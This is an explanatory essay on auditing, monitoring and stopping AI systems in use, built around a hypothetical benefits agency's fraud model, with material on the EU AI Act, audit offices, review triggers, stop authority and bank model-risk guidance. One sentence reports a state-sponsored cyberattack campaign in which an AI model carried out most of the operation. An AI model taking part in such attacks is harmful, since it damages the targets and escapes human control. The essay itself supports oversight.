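The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a system in use between its provider and its deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The invented agency's model would probably be one, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. Three articles matter most after launch:

- Article 26 covers deployers. The agency would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the model, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
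- Article 72 covers providers. The vendor would have to collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.
- Article 73 also covers providers. The vendor would have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The EU's Omnibus law postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

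In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. That goes further than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which let developers review their own safety frameworks. California's SB 813 concerns licensed verifiers of the kind Fathom proposed. The state's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct.

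The New York and EU laws differ in who does the examining and who learns the result:

| Law | Who has the duty | Who examines | Against what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | An auditor the employer hires | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | Anyone who can find the summary |
| DSA, Article 37 | The largest platforms and search engines | An auditor the platform hires | The DSA's duties, often using the platform's own benchmarks | The Commission and the public |
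| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The deployer's staff | The provider's instructions | The provider and authorities, if a risk appears |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider's staff | A monitoring plan and a definition of serious incidents | Authorities, if an incident is serious |

Only Article 26 comes close to covering capability loss. A deployer needs evidence to show that its overseers are competent, and a seeded-error test would provide it. But the article doesn't require a test of whether the agency could choose suspicious claims without the model. An auditor of hiring software, a platform or a frontier developer would have no reason to test that either.

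The laws do more about responsibility gaps, with mixed results. Local Law 144 puts the duty on employers, but most of them lease their tools and can't see the vendor's training data, so the party held responsible may know the least. The AI Act handles this better by giving each party its own duties, but it could still miss the fault that made the bakery worker lose his benefit. The vendor might argue that miscounting an employer is not a serious incident, so it wouldn't have to report the fault to the authorities.

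### Public audit offices

A public body can't replace its national audit office after a bad report, the way X replaced FTI. Audit offices can also usually demand records, and they report to a parliament, not to the managers they examine.

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine systems against a framework that covers governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. Two other organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

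That last finding is a responsibility gap. The auditors found it without waiting for anyone to be harmed, and testing either algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed it.

In 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. A count like this helps auditors decide what to examine, but it relies on what each organisation reports about itself.

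New York City has the same problem. The State Comptroller found in 2023 that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). Another audit in 2026 criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but the total doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out. An auditor could estimate the number by picking a few agencies at random and checking their contracts and software for unlisted tools.

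The US government has far more AI systems than auditors could examine one by one. Caputo notes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 high-impact ones. The Dutch audit office examined nine systems in 2022, and at that rate the 445 would take almost 50 years. Auditors would have to examine the riskiest systems and a random sample. For the rest, they would check the monitoring that M-25-21 already requires agencies to do.

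Caputo's proposal of "deference to audit" would give agencies a reason to welcome such checks. Judges reviewing a government decision would ask whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. One audit of a system could support thousands of decisions, which would save courts and agencies a lot of work.

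Agencies could arrange easy audits to win their cases, so someone independent would have to check the audits. The obvious candidates are GAO and the inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within and report to Congress. GAO published a framework for auditing federal AI in 2021. Inspectors general know their agencies better than GAO does but have less job security, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

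Auditors also need skills that legal access doesn't give them. An accountant can establish that there is only one signed form for six threshold changes, but testing whether caseworkers can still recognise a misread payslip requires someone who understands both casework and statistics.

### What 480 incidents can and cannot show

Incident records are the other main source of outside evidence, and they don't depend on an organisation's consent. Mumtaz and colleagues took their 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and used automated analysis to look for signs that organisations had followed rules such as Article 72.

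Mumtaz and colleagues rate 87.5% of the 24 incidents that internal monitoring caught as at least partly compliant with Article 72, but only 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders, such as journalists, users and regulators, brought to light. This comparison is weak evidence for their suggestion that internal monitoring may be the most effective step an organisation can take, though they may well be right.

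The comparison is partly circular. Article 72 requires monitoring, and the study judged compliance by looking for monitoring keywords and by how the incident was detected, so an organisation's finding its own problem counted as evidence that it was monitoring. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but a significance test can't correct for a measure that includes what it is supposed to explain.

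The incidents are also a selected sample, because organisations that catch a problem early may fix it before anyone outside notices. Suppose internal monitoring catches 500 of 1,000 failures. If 1% of those become public (5) and 19% of the other 500 do (95), a database of public incidents would contain 100 cases. Monitoring would then appear to catch only 5% of failures, the same share as in the study. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and the small sample of 24 incidents.

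Finally, a news report may not mention monitoring that took place. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring plan. The study found no evidence of monitoring under Article 72 in 77.1% of incidents and no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment in 99.6%. Many of those organisations may have done neither, but the articles don't contain enough information to tell. None of them could have broken Article 72 at the time, because the duty did not yet apply.

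In 57.5% of the incidents, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, usually after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. This finding is somewhat firmer because journalists are more likely to report that a company withdrew a product.

Databases like this are more useful for learning how systems fail than how often they fail. The benefits agency could search one for failures in other fraud models and use them to create planted files for its caseworkers. Reports under Article 73 could eventually add some of the missing incidents, because they should include serious ones that providers discover themselves and newspapers never hear about. How much outsiders learn from these reports will depend on whether providers report honestly and authorities publish what they receive.

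## When to review, and who can stop the system

Yearly audits and serious-incident reports could both miss the fault that cost the bakery worker his benefit, because it might appear a week after an audit and never be classed as serious. The hypothetical agency therefore needs its own rules for when to review the model again, and someone who can restrict the model or switch it off.

### Continuous, periodic and triggered review

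Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's settings, and periodic assessment of slower-changing ones, such as governance. A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, should trigger an extra review.

For the agency, the right rhythm also depends on how soon the evidence arrives:

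| Object of review | Main rhythm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, logs and share of claims flagged | Continuous | One change can affect every later claim |
| Outcomes | Yearly | Investigations take months, so early figures cover mostly simple cases |
| Staff capability | Quarterly or yearly tests | Skills can fade without setting off any alert |
| Responsibility | After a harmful error, plus a yearly sample | Memories are fresh after an error, but a pattern takes many cases |
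| Institutional effects | Yearly | They build up slowly |

Gomez and colleagues rate findings about models as going out of date fastest and findings about governance as going out of date slowest. Their ratings don't cover staff skills, but a finding about skill probably lasts only while the same people do the same work.

Across industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Each formal audit can take several weeks, so Gomez and colleagues found few documented cases of more frequent ones. For a sudden problem, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Automated auditing is faster still, but someone has to review the automated checks.

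The list of things to audit can also go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. Auditors following a yearly plan written that summer could have underrated the risk for months.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Suppose the agency finds that caseworkers catch about 80% of mistaken flags. It could record that this finding holds only while:

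- the model's version and threshold stay the same
- the planted test files still resemble the model's real mistakes
- the test is less than 12 months old.

When a finding lapses, managers can no longer cite it as evidence, though the system has not necessarily become unsafe. If the vendor updated the model every month, the finding would lapse every month too. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same past claims and renew the finding if both versions flag almost the same claims for the same reasons.

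Expiry works only for assumptions that someone thought to write down. The list above leaves out staff turnover, which matters later in the example.

### What should trigger a review

The agency should choose its triggers for a review before any results arrive, or managers may decide afterwards that a bad result doesn't count.

| Trigger | What it puts in doubt | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Findings about the flags | Read the release notes and compare versions on past claims |
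| A manager finds a new use | The original approval | Assess it as a new system |
| A test result crosses its threshold | The finding that the test supports | Repeat the test |
| Claimants win three appeals about one type of flag in a quarter | That type of flag | Read the three files together |
| A switch-off drill fails | Whether the agency can stop the model | Repair the fallback and repeat the drill |
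| Key staff leave | Fallback, supervision or appeals | Find out who can still do their work |

Some alarms will be false. Suppose claimants win 20 appeals a year, spread evenly and at random across ten types of flag. The chance that a particular type has three or more successful appeals in one quarter is about 1.4%. Across ten types and four quarters, the appeals trigger would go off by chance about once every 21 months. That is acceptable because reading three files might take an hour.

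### False alarms and the cost of reviewing too often

An alarm that leads to weeks of work needs a stricter threshold. For the quarterly test with 300 planted files, the options look like this if the true catch rate starts at 80%:

| Alarm if the catch rate is below | False alarm within a year | Alarm in one quarter if the true rate falls to 74% | Alarm in one quarter if it falls to 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
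| 77% | 44% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 75% | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| 72% | 1% | 25% | 90% |

The figures allow for some similarity between one caseworker's results in the same quarter (ρ = 0.1) and treat the quarters as independent. A threshold of 75% seems a reasonable compromise, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If the agency tracked 12 independent indicators with the same false-alarm rate, it would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

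Repeating a test before escalating removes most false alarms, because the chance of the result falling below 75% twice in a row by luck is about 0.1%. If the alarm is real, though, the delay lets more mistaken flags through. In the earlier example, the model made 235 mistaken flags a year, so a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 68% would let about 28 more through each year. Waiting a month to confirm the fall would expose about two more people to an investigation based on a mistaken flag.

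Gomez and colleagues also warn that auditing too often can cause "assurance fatigue", a term they take from Schuett. The people under audit have to attend interviews, find documents and track repairs, which takes time from their main work. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that cost leads some organisations to avoid monitoring altogether. After two years of stable results, the agency could run the planted-file test twice a year instead of four times. This would save 300 hours a year, but a decline could go unnoticed three months longer.

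### What makes stop authority real

Stop authority is the recognised power to restrict, suspend or withdraw a system in use. A restriction might switch off one type of flag or require a second check. Suspension turns the whole model off for a time, and withdrawal ends its use. This power works in practice only if four conditions hold.

The power to restrict or suspend the model should belong to a named person, with a deputy for absences. If a whole committee holds it, each member can wait for someone else to act. The agency head can already suspend the model, but she also answers to the minister for its savings. The agency could therefore let its risk manager restrict or suspend the model for up to 30 days, after which the board decides.

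The agency also needs a working fallback, or the holder will be choosing between a faulty model and no service.

The risk manager who can stop the system needs protection from pressure. The board should decide this person's pay and any dismissal, as with the head of internal audit, and savings from the model should not affect either decision.

The agency also needs a rule for restarting the model. Before the backlog grows and managers start asking for the model back, the holder should record what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. One person should be able to stop the model, but restarting it should require agreement from someone who neither runs it nor depends on it.

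Stopping a system can also do harm, so a hospital might keep a flawed sepsis alert running and add a second check. The benefits agency can suspend its fraud model on weaker evidence because less is at stake if the model stops.

### How capability loss can make stopping impossible

An agency can lose the practical ability to stop a model while keeping the legal power to do so. In the earlier examples, 4,000 investigations a year found about 800 improper claims when the model chose which claims to investigate. Practised caseworkers choosing for themselves would have found about 600. If they had lost the skill and chose no better than chance, they would find only about 170, because about 4.25% of all claims are improper.

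If caseworkers kept the skill, a month's suspension would therefore miss about 17 improper claims that the model would have found, compared with about 53 if they lost it. These estimates rest on small samples, but they show how losing the skill makes a suspension harder to justify. Choosing at random would also send investigators to about 630 more honest claimants a year.

When lives are at risk, an institution may depend on a system too much to suspend it even briefly. A hospital that relies on sepsis alerts for patient care, as those testing Epic's updated model did, can switch to another model but can't turn the alerts off without a replacement.

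### How US banks review their models

Banks have the most established practice of scheduled model review. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covered models for purposes such as lending and measuring risk. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed.

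Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The guidance suggested testing influence by checking whether validators' findings have led the bank to change its models or how it uses them. It also warned that a model's users are less likely to question results that benefit them. A fraud unit has the same bias if each flag makes its performance look better.

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which leaves more to each bank:

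| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence of validators | Generally no role in building or using the model | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | No equivalent provision |
| Loss of a vendor's model | Contingency plan and in-house knowledge | No equivalent provision |
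| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Examiners do not criticize a bank just for ignoring the new guidance, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The change is smaller for community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told them its guidance did not require yearly validation.

The excluded systems are the ones that can act with the least supervision. In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examiners. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order introduced. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also consider whether a bank can contain a failure while continuing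 its critical work. The framework creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, but it points banks towards procedures for suspending systems and reversing harmful actions.

By June, bank examiners were already asking about "kill switches" and contingency plans, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they also wanted to know how banks could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examiners.

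The benefits agency could reasonably copy the yearly review and the power to restrict a model's use from the 2011 guidance. But neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance reports how often such reviews catch a faulty model, and banks also have examiners who return repeatedly to question them. The agency also has to count harm to claimants, whereas the 2026 guidance defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, which would leave out harm that falls only on a customer.

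### One year at the agency

The calendar below assigns each test to a body that can act on the result. The thresholds are invented, so another organisation would have to set its own.

| When | Evidence | Who collects it | Who judges it | Threshold for action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Share of claims flagged, log of threshold changes | Data team | Risk manager | Share outside 8.5% to 11.5%, or an unsigned change | Explanation in 2 working days |
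| January, April, July, October | 300 planted files with mistaken flags | Testing group outside the fraud unit | Standing committee | Less than 75% caught | Retest in 30 days |
| January, April, July, October | Successful appeals by type of flag | Appeals officers | Standing committee | Three about one type | Read the files in 5 working days |
| February | Prepared claims without flags | Testing group | Standing committee | Score 10 points below baseline | Training plan in 60 days |
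| March | Random audit sample and hold-out claims | Analysts and investigators outside the fraud unit | Standing committee | No clear gain from the model | Decision on its future in 60 days |
| May | Two-week switch-off drill | Testing group | Standing committee | Backlog above 320 claims | New drill in 90 days |
| June | 30 wrongful refusals, each traced to its causes | Two reviewers outside the fraud unit | Standing committee | A known fault that nobody had a duty to pass on | Named person in 30 days |
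| September | Waits, exceptions, cost of leaving the vendor | Risk manager | Board's risk committee | Median wait above 10 days for someone who can change a decision | Plan by the next meeting |
| November | Committee minutes, overdue actions, sample of logs | Internal audit | Board | An accepted action more than 90 days late | Next board meeting |
| December | All current findings | Standing committee | Board | No valid finding on outcomes or capability | Restriction from 1 January |

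The external auditor should examine the whole process at least once during its four-year term, including whether the board acted on what it learned.

### From a failed test to a closed finding

Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of the planted flags in the first January test, then 79%, 77% and 76% in the next three. None of these results crosses the threshold, though together they may reflect a decline. The following January, caseworkers catch 204 of 300, or 68%.

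The testing group notifies the standing committee and the risk manager on 10 January. The old finding lapses, and a retest with new files gives 69%. The group then breaks down the January results and finds that the 36 experienced caseworkers caught 142 of 180 planted flags (79%), but the 24 who joined after launch caught only 62 of 120 (52%). When the group returns the missed files to the newer caseworkers and tells them the flags are wrong, they find the mistake in only 17 of 58, so most of these caseworkers need training.

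On 12 February, the committee recommends a restriction, and the risk manager imposes it the same day. Newer caseworkers can no longer act on a flag until an experienced colleague has checked the file. They handle about 134 flagged claims a month, so at 20 minutes each, the checks take each experienced caseworker about 75 minutes a month. If colleagues catch 79% of the mistakes that newer caseworkers miss, the two together will catch about 90% of all mistakes. The real figure is probably lower, because some files are hard for everyone.

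Internal audit then samples 50 of the restricted files and finds that six have no second check, because the software lets caseworkers skip it. The data team fixes the software. The auditors also conclude that harder test files did not cause the fall, since experienced caseworkers did about as well as the whole staff had a year earlier.

The board meets before the 30 days run out. It keeps the restriction, pays for training and agrees to lift the restriction once newer caseworkers catch at least 75% of planted flags in two consecutive quarterly tests. They catch 65% in April, 77% in July and 78% in October, so the board lifts the restriction in November. It keeps the quarterly tests because the 95% interval for the July and October results combined, about 71% to 84%, includes rates below 75%.

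The committee closes the finding and records the cause, the remedy and the evidence that the remedy worked. The new finding adds the assumption that every caseworker who has joined since the last test has completed the training.

### If the committee can only advise

Now suppose that the agency head is the only person outside the fraud unit who can restrict the model, and leaves the matter to the unit's manager. The test results and the committee's recommendation are the same. The manager has 30 days to reply and rejects the second check because his experienced staff are busy. The board receives a copy of the rejection, but its next meeting is three months away.

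With 235 mistaken flags a year, newer caseworkers would let about four through each month without the second check and about one with it. Over four months without the check, about 12 more people would be investigated because of a mistaken flag. The committee found the problem and its cause and proposed a cheap remedy, but the person whose unit would pay for it decided whether to adopt it.

An advisory committee can still work without the power to order changes, and the manager may sometimes be right to refuse its recommendations. The agency can adopt a rule that if the manager rejects a restriction or doesn't answer within 30 days, the restriction takes effect anyway and only the board can lift it. The fraud unit would then have to convince the board that the existing check is good enough.
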